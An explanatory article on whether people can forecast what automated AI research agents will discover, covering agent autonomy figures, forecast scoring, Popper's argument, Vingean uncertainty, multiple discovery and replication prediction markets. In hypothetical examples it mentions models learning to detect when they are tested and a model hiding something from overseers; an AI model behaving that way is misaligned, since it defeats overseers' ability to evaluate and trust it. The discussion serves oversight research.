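# Can anyone predict what automated AI research will discover?

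## What it means to predict a discovery, and how forecasts are scored

Automated AI research is research on AI systems in which AI agents propose, run and interpret the experiments with little human direction. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task on its own, writing code, running it and reading the output. The leading AI laboratories now do a good deal of their work this way, or close to it. The agents can run thousands of experiments, far more than anyone can follow closely, so the people who oversee the research have to judge in advance which lines of work could matter and which could do harm. Any such judgement is a forecast, a statement about a result the forecaster cannot yet see, and someone can score it once the result is known.

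### What the agents do now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI classifies the work using the research group Epoch AI's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

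How often the agents succeed depends heavily on the task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents finished, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

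Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), though some of the ratings behind the figure come from Claude itself. Yang Chen, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), also reported, from Anthropic's figures, that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time in August and that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Fully automated AI research is therefore not yet standard practice, though automation is increasing quickly.

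People still mostly choose what to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar pattern in two case studies, where the agents were sound engineers but had poor judgement about what makes a publishable result and trouble abandoning approaches that weren't working. The skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth the effort, and of interpreting their results, is usually called research taste. Agents may already have it in narrower forms. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and left them only the design and interpretation of experiments, and the best model needed less than half the computing time of the expert baseline. However, those tasks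 gave quick, clear feedback, which much research lacks.

When people choose the experiments, an overseer can tell roughly from their plan what kind of result to expect. If agents choose them, the overseer has to predict which experiments the agents will run as well as the results.

### Six things one might predict

"Predicting a discovery" covers several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty, and one example can illustrate them all. An agent proposes training a language model on easy texts first and hard ones later, instead of in the usual random order. The result is measured by the model's loss, where a lower loss means a smaller average error when the model predicts texts that the laboratory kept out of training.

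The easiest thing to predict is whether a known result will hold up. Suppose the agent has tried the easy-first order on a small model and reports that the loss fell. The forecaster predicts whether it would fall again in a replication, where another team repeats the run with new data. The forecaster has plenty of evidence to use, including how large the reported gain was, how many runs support it, and how many other ideas the agent tried before it found one to report.

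The next kind of prediction is the direction of a new result. For example, nobody has tried the easy-first order on a model a hundred times larger, so a forecaster could predict whether it would lower or raise the loss there. A coin flip would be right half the time, and someone who knows that most proposed changes do nothing useful can do better without thinking about text order.

Predicting the size of the result is harder. The forecaster has to estimate the treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to the measured outcome of an experiment. Here, it is the loss with easy texts first minus the loss with a random shuffle. A laboratory cares much more about this number than about its sign, because a tiny gain may not be worth the trouble of sorting the texts.

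A forecaster may also have to pick the best of several listed options, and much of research taste consists of making such choices. If the agent proposes eight different orders and the laboratory can do only one full-size run, the forecaster needs to know which order helps most, but not by how much. When the eight help by similar amounts, small errors in estimating each are enough to put the wrong one on top. A random pick is right only one time in eight.

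A harder task is to predict which open question researchers will settle, and when. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether anyone will publish, by the end of 2027, an order for training text that halves the computing power needed to reach a given loss. The answer depends on whether such an order exists, how many agents search for it, how much hardware they get, and whether a laboratory that finds it publishes it. A forecaster can therefore be right about the science and still be wrong about the date by years.

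The last case is a finding that nobody has thought of yet. For example, an agent reading the logs of the easy-first runs might notice that these models have learned to tell when someone is testing them. Nobody could have given this a probability beforehand, because nobody had described the event, so there is no forecast to score. The nearest substitute is to forecast a class of events, such as "at least one of these thousand runs will produce a behaviour that the safety team flags as dangerous." That forecast can be scored because it has a yes-or-no answer, but it leaves out what the behaviour will be, which an overseer would most like to know.

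This order of difficulty is only rough. When engineers have measured a smooth trend for years, the size of the next result can be easier to guess than whether an untested intervention will help or hurt in a field with no theory.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasts can come from a single expert, the average of a survey, an AI model, or a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A contract that pays a dollar and trades at 70 cents implies a 70% chance. Two separate qualities matter in a set of such probabilities, whatever their source.

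Forecasts are scored on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given 70% should happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating. If 60% of all proposed training changes work, someone who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish good proposals from bad ones. That person is using the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all cases, and anyone who claims foresight should at least beat it.

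The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is the calculation for five invented forecasts, each about whether a change to training will lower the loss.

| Proposed change | Forecast | Did the loss fall? | Squared gap |
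|---|---|---|---|
| Easy texts first | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Duplicate texts removed | 0.9 | yes (1) | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| More computer code in the mix | 0.6 | yes (1) | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Longer texts | 0.6 | no (0) | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Hard texts first | 0.2 | no (0) | 0.2² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.58, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.116, which looks excellent. If removing duplicates had failed to help, its squared gap would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the score would have been 0.276, worse than saying 50% every time. Five forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, and a handful of confident misses can dominate the score even on a much longer list.

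The error is squared so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true chance of an event. If that chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p, so exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen the expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

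### Taking the score apart

A single number does not show why a forecaster did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split it:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Computing the parts requires grouping the forecasts by stated probability and finding how often the event happened in each group. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the event's frequency in that group. Resolution, this formula's name for discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. The formula subtracts it because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events. In the notation of *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026), where F is the forecast and Y is the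 outcome, the three parts are E[(F − E[Y|F])²], Var(E[Y|F]) and Var(Y).

In the table, both of the changes rated 0.9 worked, one of the two rated 0.6 did, and the one rated 0.2 did not. The gaps between forecast and frequency are therefore 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Squared and weighted by the number of forecasts in each group, they give a calibration error of 0.016. The base rate is three in five, or 0.6, and the group frequencies of 1, 0.5 and 0 differ from it by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, which gives a resolution of 0.14. Uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. And 0.016 − 0.14 + 0.24 is 0.116, as before. (Groups this small flatter the forecaster. A forecast that sits alone in its group always has a frequency of exactly 0 or 1, which counts as sharp separation even when it was luck.)

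Real forecasts can have almost no resolution. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, runs a contest in which teams' automated systems rate how likely published research claims are to replicate. In the first round, claims replicated about half the time regardless of their rating, and no team scored better than 0.25.

The uncertainty term is also the fair baseline for comparing scores. In the contest's second round, 55% of the claims replicated. A forecaster who knew only that rate would give every claim a probability of 0.55. The squared error would be 0.45², or 0.2025, for the 55% of claims that replicated, and 0.55², or 0.3025, for the other 45%. The weighted average is 0.2475. The split gives the same figure, because this forecaster has no calibration error and no resolution, which leaves only the uncertainty term, 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. A team with that score would have beaten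 the 0.25 that comes from giving every claim a probability of 0.5, but without showing that it could tell one claim from another. Nobody knows the exact rate in advance, but a forecaster who used the first round's rate of 52% would have scored 0.2484, only slightly worse.

A low Brier score means little unless it is compared with the uncertainty of the same set of events, especially when those events are rare rather than close to 50% likely. If one experiment in a hundred turns up something dangerous, a forecaster who says "1%" about every experiment earns a Brier score of 0.0099. That score looks excellent, but the forecasts would never help an overseer decide which experiment to stop.

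### Other measures

Researchers who care only about discrimination often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has three successes and two failures, which makes six pairs. The success has the higher rating in five of them and the sixth is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 5.5 out of 6, or about 0.92. Dividing all five forecasts by ten would ruin their calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. An overseer who wants to rank experiments for review could still use those forecasts, but one who has to decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable needs calibrated ones.

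Forecasts of how large an effect will be need different measures. R², or explained variance, is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, from 0 to 1. Many researchers compute it by squaring the correlation between forecasts and results. This version does not penalize errors of scale, so a forecaster who predicts every treatment effect to be three times its true size still scores a perfect 1. For ordered lists, rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order matches the true one, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. It can also mislead a laboratory that can afford only one run, because a forecaster may put eight text orders almost exactly in their true sequence and still swap the first two.

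### Results the forecaster could not have seen

All these measures assume that the forecaster did not already know the answer. This is fairly easy to ensure with people, because testers can ask them before the experiment starts. Language models are trained on a large part of the public internet, and if that included a published result, a correct "forecast" of it may just be recall. Testers therefore use results that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its developer added nothing to its training data, because these should be new to the model. If the answers reach the model anyway, the problem is called leakage.

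A little leakage can spoil a test. The Center for Open Science wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before it would consider automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research. Suppose half of a set of claims replicate, and the outcomes of one claim in five have leaked to a model. The model predicts those correctly with certainty and gives the rest a 50% chance. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, right at the threshold, and its AUC is 0.68, even though it has no ability to predict the outcomes it hasn't seen.

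Answers can leak even when a model is tested only on results published after its training cutoff. A preprint or conference talk may have revealed a result months before the publication date the testers use. A model with web access can look up the answer whatever its cutoff. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer, to human forecasters as well as models, because few people would ask whether a new text order halves the cost of training unless something like that had happened.

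The safer designs use results that were not public when the forecaster answered. For its second round, the Center for Open Science introduced 130 new claims and released the outcomes of the first 132 for the teams to train on. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their eight research tasks from scratch, have not released them, and hid the final test scores from the model under evaluation. They call a test prospective if the judgement comes before anyone knows the outcome of the chosen experiment. They say most dedicated tests of research judgement are retrospective. In these tests, a model ranks finished papers, or researchers check its ideas against papers that later did well. Forecasters can also be tested on unpublished work, because the scientists who did it can grade the answers and an agent cannot look them up.

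Even new questions stop being a valid test for a model once it has been trained on text that contains the answers. Comparing old and new models on the same questions then favours the newer ones because they have trained on the answers. An AI laboratory can keep drawing new questions from its own unpublished experiments, but outsiders mostly cannot. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

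## Arguments about whether discoveries can be predicted at all

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can say anything useful about a discovery before it happens. He was arguing against "historicists", thinkers such as Marx who believed that history follows laws that scholars can use to predict its course.

### Popper's argument

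Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in full. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
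5. So historicists are pursuing a mistaken aim.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming knowledge of his day. He was wrong because he could not foresee what people would later learn about producing food.

The argument depends on its second step, which Popper found convincing in itself because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example that anyone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his reasoning was not a proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a proof, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no scientific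 predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Intuitively, if a machine worked out on Monday what it would conclude on Friday, it would already have reached that conclusion on Monday.

How much Popper's argument rules out depends on what "anticipate" means. A mathematician who writes out tomorrow's proof today has proved the theorem today, so nobody can state the full content of a proof before someone finds it. But a forecaster can give a 70% chance that a proof will appear within a year without knowing any of its steps. When the question is yes or no, a forecaster can even write down the full answer before the experiment, such as "the loss will fall." The forecaster still lacks the evidence that would turn a 70% belief into knowledge, but Popper's argument does not show that the 70% estimate is no better than a guess.

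One of Popper's favourite examples of a scientific test also suggests that some discoveries can be predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle then found Neptune there. Popper could reply that the real discovery was the calculation, which nobody could have anticipated without doing it. That seems fair, but he would then be conceding that people can know a lot about an observation before anyone makes it.

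Popper limited his argument to unconditional prophecies about whole societies, and accepted conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow". Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, he argued, only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. A forecast of an experiment is mostly conditional, such as "if a laboratory trains this model on easy texts first, its loss will fall". A forecast that somebody will publish a better training method by 2027 is much closer to the prophecies he objected to, because it depends on what many people learn and decide before then.

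Popper also distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when conditions change. Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that predicting advanced AI differs from predicting the climate only in degree. Masrani replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends. This is a weakness of AI forecasts, but it only refutes those that treat a trend as certain. Someone who knows that four in five similar trends lasted another year can give this one an 80% chance of doing the same, and others can score that forecast.

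The proof about self-prediction also does not rule out one predictor foreseeing the results of another. People who oversee AI agents are in that position, but predicting the agents' results is hard because the agents may be faster and better at the work than they are.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge met this difficulty when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned the story down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the problem using IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, as an example. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to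 build something that played better than they did.

They still knew that it would try to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, develops this point in *Belief in Intelligence*. Suppose a chess amateur watches Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster. The amateur can only guess at the best move in each position, so the guess is the same whichever player is moving. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the amateur's forecast of who will win. Likewise, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city may have no idea which way the friend will turn next and still be confident of getting there.

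Arbital makes this more precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecasts of the next move are then the same for both players and can be perfectly calibrated, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a far better chance against RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that you missed something, while an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

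All of this depends on knowing the goal and being able to recognise success, which often isn't possible in research. Research also differs from chess because a researcher can't influence which answer is true, whereas Kasparov's moves help determine who wins. A very capable agent is more likely to settle a conjecture, but its skill has no effect on whether the conjecture is true. Engineering goals are closer to chess. A better agent is more likely to find a training order that lowers the loss, if one exists, so its record on similar tasks is a reasonable basis for a forecast.

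When an agent's goal is to "find out something interesting about this model", its overseer can predict little more than that it will come back with something. Even when the overseer can count on the agent reaching a more specific goal, they can't predict what it will find along the way. The findings that most worry an overseer are often these by-products, and one of them may be dangerous.

The RandomBlue comparison also shows why a strange proposal is hard to judge. An odd experiment may be an excellent idea or a mistake, and the overseer can't tell which from its oddness without knowing how good the agent's judgement is. The problem gets worse when agents build other agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* notes that whoever approves a successor's design must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do.

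An exception is a domain as small and closed as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and no player, however intelligent, can surprise them.

### When running the process is the only way to find out

A process can also be unpredictable without being intelligent. The physicist Stephen Wolfram used the term computational irreducibility for cases where there is no quicker way to get a result than running the process step by step. Yudkowsky gives the opposite example of a coin that starts heads up and turns over every minute. You can work out that it will be heads up after a hundred minutes without tracking each turn, because a hundred is even.

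The weather has no such shortcut, according to an answer in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011). The only way to learn tomorrow's weather in detail is to wait, even if nothing about it is random, because any smaller model is inaccurate and tiny errors grow. That answer conflates two obstacles, imperfect measurement and irreducibility. If a measurement error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times larger after ten days (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so each further ten days of forecast needs measurements about a thousand times more precise. Irreducibility would remain even if the measurements were perfect, because the forecaster would still have to compute every step.

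Irreducibility limits how well we can predict a process in detail, but a forecast can beat the base rate without an exact shortcut. For example, we can predict that July in London will probably be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next July. Training a large model may be similar. A few small runs may give a good estimate of its loss even if there is no shortcut to its billions of final parameters. Whether small runs also reveal the behaviours that matter for safety is an empirical question that irreducibility doesn't settle.

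### Discoveries made more than once

Simultaneous inventions seem to offer more hope that discoveries can be predicted. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray. In an essay excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter adds the light bulb, the integrated circuit and the jet engine, each of which two people developed independently at about the same time. If separate people keep making the same discovery, perhaps it was ready to be made and an observer could have predicted it.

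In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. But according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they also called inventions unknowable in advance. The sociologist Robert Merton argued for inevitability in 1961 with 264 multiple discoveries, and Dean Keith Simonton later spent a decade collecting 1,434.

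*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) lists Kuratowski's theorem on graphs and Cook's theorem in computer science among the simultaneous discoveries. It also describes theorems about volumes of revolution that Pappus found around the year 300 and Paul Guldin independently rediscovered in the seventeenth century. Anyone may have been able to find these theorems, but knowing that would not have helped a forecaster predict when someone would, since the two discoveries came thirteen centuries apart.

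Recent studies search for multiples automatically, but it is hard to establish that the discoveries were independent. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) treats papers as twins if they appeared in the same year and other authors repeatedly cite them side by side. Some of these twins cite each other, and journal editors may have arranged to publish them together. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) instead looks for papers with very similar positions in the later citation network. The ten papers whose scores differed most between its measure and an older citation index all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs. But its definition of simultaneous breakthroughs includes one team spreading a single discovery over several papers, so a match does not show that two teams worked independently.

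There is also a simple objection to reading inevitability into any such list: with enough searchers, coincidences happen anyway. Suppose there are 10,000 findable results and 5,000 researchers, each of whom finds one of them at random. The average result has λ = 0.5 finders, and the Poisson formula gives the chance that exactly k people find it:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

The middle column of this table shows the expected numbers. In the last column, 1,000 of the results are "ripe" and account for half of all the finds.

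| Number of finders | All results equally easy | 1,000 ripe results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,065 | 6,899 |
| 1 | 3,033 | 2,099 |
| 2 | 758 | 520 |
| 3 | 126 | 238 |
| 4 or more | 18 | 244 |

In the middle column, two or more people find 902 of the results, nearly a quarter of all those that anyone finds. A historian could list hundreds of these multiple discoveries, even though no result in that world is bound to be discovered and most never are.

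The two worlds differ mainly in the bottom row, and the historical data look more like the uneven world. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four datasets: Merton's list, Simonton's list, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 from a large citation database. All four had more discoveries made many times than expected under a Poisson model. They take this as support for Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable, though not for his mathematics.

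Lists of multiples can't show that discovery was inevitable, because they leave out everything that nobody found. A long tail can come from results that were ready to be found, but also from researchers who influence one another. The citation method is loose as well, since it counts papers as simultaneous discoveries if they displace the same earlier work. One of its main examples pairs Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA with James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. The method can also miss real simultaneous discoveries, because it relies on an index of how far a paper displaces earlier work. Kim and colleagues show that a single citation from one paper in a pair to the other can swing that index from its maximum to its minimum.

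Still, if some results are riper than others, forecasters can use that difference. In the invented example, somebody finds 92% of the ripe results but only 24% of the rest. A forecaster who could tell the two groups apart would discriminate well without knowing the content of any discovery. However, agreement among thousands of agents running on the same model is poor evidence of ripeness, because they may converge on an idea only because they share the same tendencies.

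### Finding what nobody was looking for

Merton also brought the word "serendipity", meaning unexpected and beneficial discovery, into the social sciences. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, started from Merton's archives and sorted examples of such discoveries into four types.

| Type | Was there a target? | What the discovery solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | yes | the intended problem, by an unexpected route |
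| Walpolian | yes | a different problem |
| Bushian | no | a problem people already had |
| Stephanian | no | a problem that arose only later |

Serendipitous discoveries are therefore not always impossible to forecast. Mertonian and Bushian discoveries solve problems that were already known, so someone could have asked in advance whether those problems would be solved, and a forecast could have been right even if the solution came by an unexpected route. A Walpolian discovery may answer a question that someone in another field had already written down. Stephanian discoveries are the hardest to forecast because the problems they solve do not exist yet. For example, an agent might record an odd pattern inside a model today that becomes important only when a later model uses it to hide something.

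A collection of examples cannot show how common each type of discovery is, because people remember the accidents that led to useful results. To measure this, researchers would have to list the expected findings of many projects beforehand, then count how many of the important results were not on the list.

### What data could settle

Popper's argument does not rule out skill at forecasting the answers to clearly stated questions, but only scoring the forecasts can show whether they beat the base rate. If they never do, prediction is harder than his argument implies.

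If the chess argument is right, then as agents improve, people should get worse at guessing which experiments the agents will run but stay good at guessing whether they will reach a stated goal. That ability should not extend to guessing whether the answer to an open question is yes or no.

If training is irreducible in the ways that matter, forecasts from small runs should fail on large ones, even when the small runs are careful and numerous. If the state of a field makes certain discoveries likely, forecasters should give higher probabilities beforehand to results that several independent teams go on to find than to results that only one team finds. Testing the second prediction requires forecasts recorded before the discoveries, because lists that historians compiled afterwards can't show what forecasters expected.

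## Markets and surveys on whether published findings will replicate

Researchers have recorded and scored forecasts of replications since 2012, mostly in psychology and economics. Replications suit this work because they give a yes-or-no answer within a few months. The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed in his 1995 article "Could Gambling Save Science?" that scientists should bet money on disputed claims. The odds would show what informed people believed, and a researcher who doubted a fashionable result could earn money by betting against it.

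Settling these bets requires replicating the studies, which is expensive. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, credit Hanson with a cheaper approach, which is to open markets on many studies and replicate only a random few after trading has closed. Traders would have to price every study carefully, because any of them might be replicated.

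### How a replication market works

Dreber and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 studies would replicate in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large effort to repeat published experiments from three leading journals. They opened markets on 23 studies in November 2012, with 47 active traders, and on 21 more in October 2014, with 45. A replication normally counted as a success if it found an effect in the same direction as the original with a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a result "statistically significant". The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect.

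Each trader started with $100 and could read the original papers and the replication plans. For every study, they could buy "yes" contracts, which paid $1 if the result replicated, or "no" contracts, which paid $1 if it did not. Nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run.

With so few traders, a buyer would often have to wait for a seller. A program therefore took the other side of every trade, using a pricing formula that Hanson also devised:

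price = e^(s/b) / (e^(s/b) + 1)

Here s is the number of "yes" contracts the program has sold so far minus the number of "no" contracts, and b, which is 100 in these markets, sets how much a trade moves the price. The price starts at 50 cents because s is 0 before anyone trades.

Suppose a trader thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating and spends $10 on "yes" contracts, which start at 50 cents each. The price rises as the trader buys, so the $10 buys 19.09 contracts instead of 20, at an average of 52 cents, and the price ends at 54.8 cents. If the finding replicates, the contracts pay $19.09, for a profit of $9.09. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $10. By the trader's own estimate, the contracts are worth 0.7 × $19.09, or $13.36, so they look like a good buy.

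The next contract, at 54.8 cents, still looks cheap to a trader who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating. But pushing the price to 70 cents would cost about $51 in total, half the trader's money, and there are about twenty other markets to trade in. Anyone who thinks 54.8 cents is too high can buy "no" contracts at 45.2 cents, which pushes the price back down.

The formula rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does. A trader who moves the price from 50% up to q and keeps the contracts gains 100 × ln(2q) dollars if the finding replicates and 100 × ln(2(1 − q)) dollars, a negative amount, if it fails. The expected gain is largest when q equals the trader's own probability. If stakes are small, traders may run out of money before the price reaches that probability. The organisers cover the program's losses, which can reach 100 × ln 2, or about $69, on each study.

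Dreber and colleagues settled the first set of contracts five months after trading closed. Each "yes" contract paid $1 if the finding had replicated, nothing if it had not, and the market price if the replication was still running. Some results could have leaked to traders, because the replicating teams already knew eight of them when the first markets closed, although the teams had agreed to keep them secret until then.

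### How accurate the markets were

Final prices in those markets ranged from 13% to 88% and averaged 55%. Teams finished 41 replications, and 16 of the findings (39%) replicated. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a finding would replicate, the markets were right about 29 of the 41 (71%). The traders also filled in a survey before trading began, and their average answer was right for only 23 of 40 findings. Weighting the answers by how well people said they knew the topic lowered that to 20.

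The markets' 71% success rate is only ten points better than the 61% they would have scored by predicting that no study would replicate. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a post on the blog Replication Index, makes this objection and a second one, that the original article does not report how accuracy differed between the two sets of markets. Prices were right for 91% of the studies in 2012 and 53% in 2014. Each set had only about twenty studies, so neither figure is a good guide to how accurate the next market will be.

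*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these markets with three later sets, for a total of 103 findings, 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. In this table, a price or average survey answer of at least 50% counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate.

| Replication project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
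| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

Predicting that none of the 103 findings would replicate would have been right only 51% of the time, so the blog's first objection doesn't apply to the larger set. The markets' accuracy varied between projects, however. In experimental economics they did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate, while for the *Nature* and *Science* papers they were wrong about only three of 21.

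Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50% replicated, while about a third of those priced above 50% failed to replicate. A laboratory that used such a market to identify doubtful results would have found many of them but also missed many.

The published summary figures are enough to work out the markets' Brier score. The average squared gap equals the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance, plus the square of the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. For the markets, that is

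0.044 + 0.250 − 0.122 + 0.020 = 0.192

The same sum gives about 0.206 for the survey, and a forecaster who knew only the base rate would have scored 0.250. The last term in the markets' sum, 0.020, arises because prices were too optimistic, averaging 14 percentage points above the share of findings that replicated. Without that error, the markets would have scored about 0.17.

Some of the apparent optimism may come from replications that missed real effects. In two of the projects, the samples were large enough to detect an effect of the originally reported size about 90% of the time. Published effects tend to be inflated, so those replications could easily miss a real but smaller effect, and a trader who correctly judged the effect real and bet that it would replicate would lose money.

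Markets take more effort to run than surveys, and it isn't clear that they are worth it. The two sets of forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.84, and the difference between 73% and 66% could be due to chance, although the markets' average error was reliably smaller. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour of trading.

### Classic experiments and COVID-19 preprints

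Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026), Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues ran markets on whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Students at the University of Hong Kong then repeated the experiments. Traders were again too optimistic. The average price implied a 70% chance of replication, but 57% of the findings replicated. Prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, though with only 28 studies the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69.

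The markets and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, while predicting that every study would replicate would have been correct for 16. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the markets and 0.24 for the survey, compared with 0.245 for always forecasting the base rate. As in the first psychology markets, the results were much better for one batch than the other, with a correlation of 0.08 for the studies from 2019 and 0.56 for those from 2020. Chance could easily produce this difference also.

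Forecasters have also tried group discussion instead of trading. In the Australian project repliCATS, each person reads the paper and privately writes down a probability with reasons. The group then sees and discusses everyone's answers, each person privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci et al., 2024) reports forecasts made this way for 100 claims from papers that had not yet gone through peer review, and compares the forecasts with 29 replications whose samples were large enough to be informative.

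Groups of beginners classified 69% of those claims correctly, and more experienced groups 61%. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 66%. Both kinds of group predicted the overall replication rate closely (65% and 69%) but showed little sign of being able to tell which claims would replicate. Their ratings of single claims correlated with the outcomes at only 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, and neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Correcting every crowd for optimism would be risky, because subtracting 14 points from each forecast would have helped in the Hong Kong markets but made the forecasts here worse.

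Expertise seems to help less than one might expect. Marcoci and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople and first-year psychology students judged whether 27 studies would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only a short description, and 67% of the time when they also saw how strong the statistical evidence was. Specialists who forecast replications of five mouse studies in cancer research correctly predicted statistical significance in 30% of cases, because they were too optimistic and none of the five replicated. Five studies are too few to show much about specialists in general.

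### The SCORE programme

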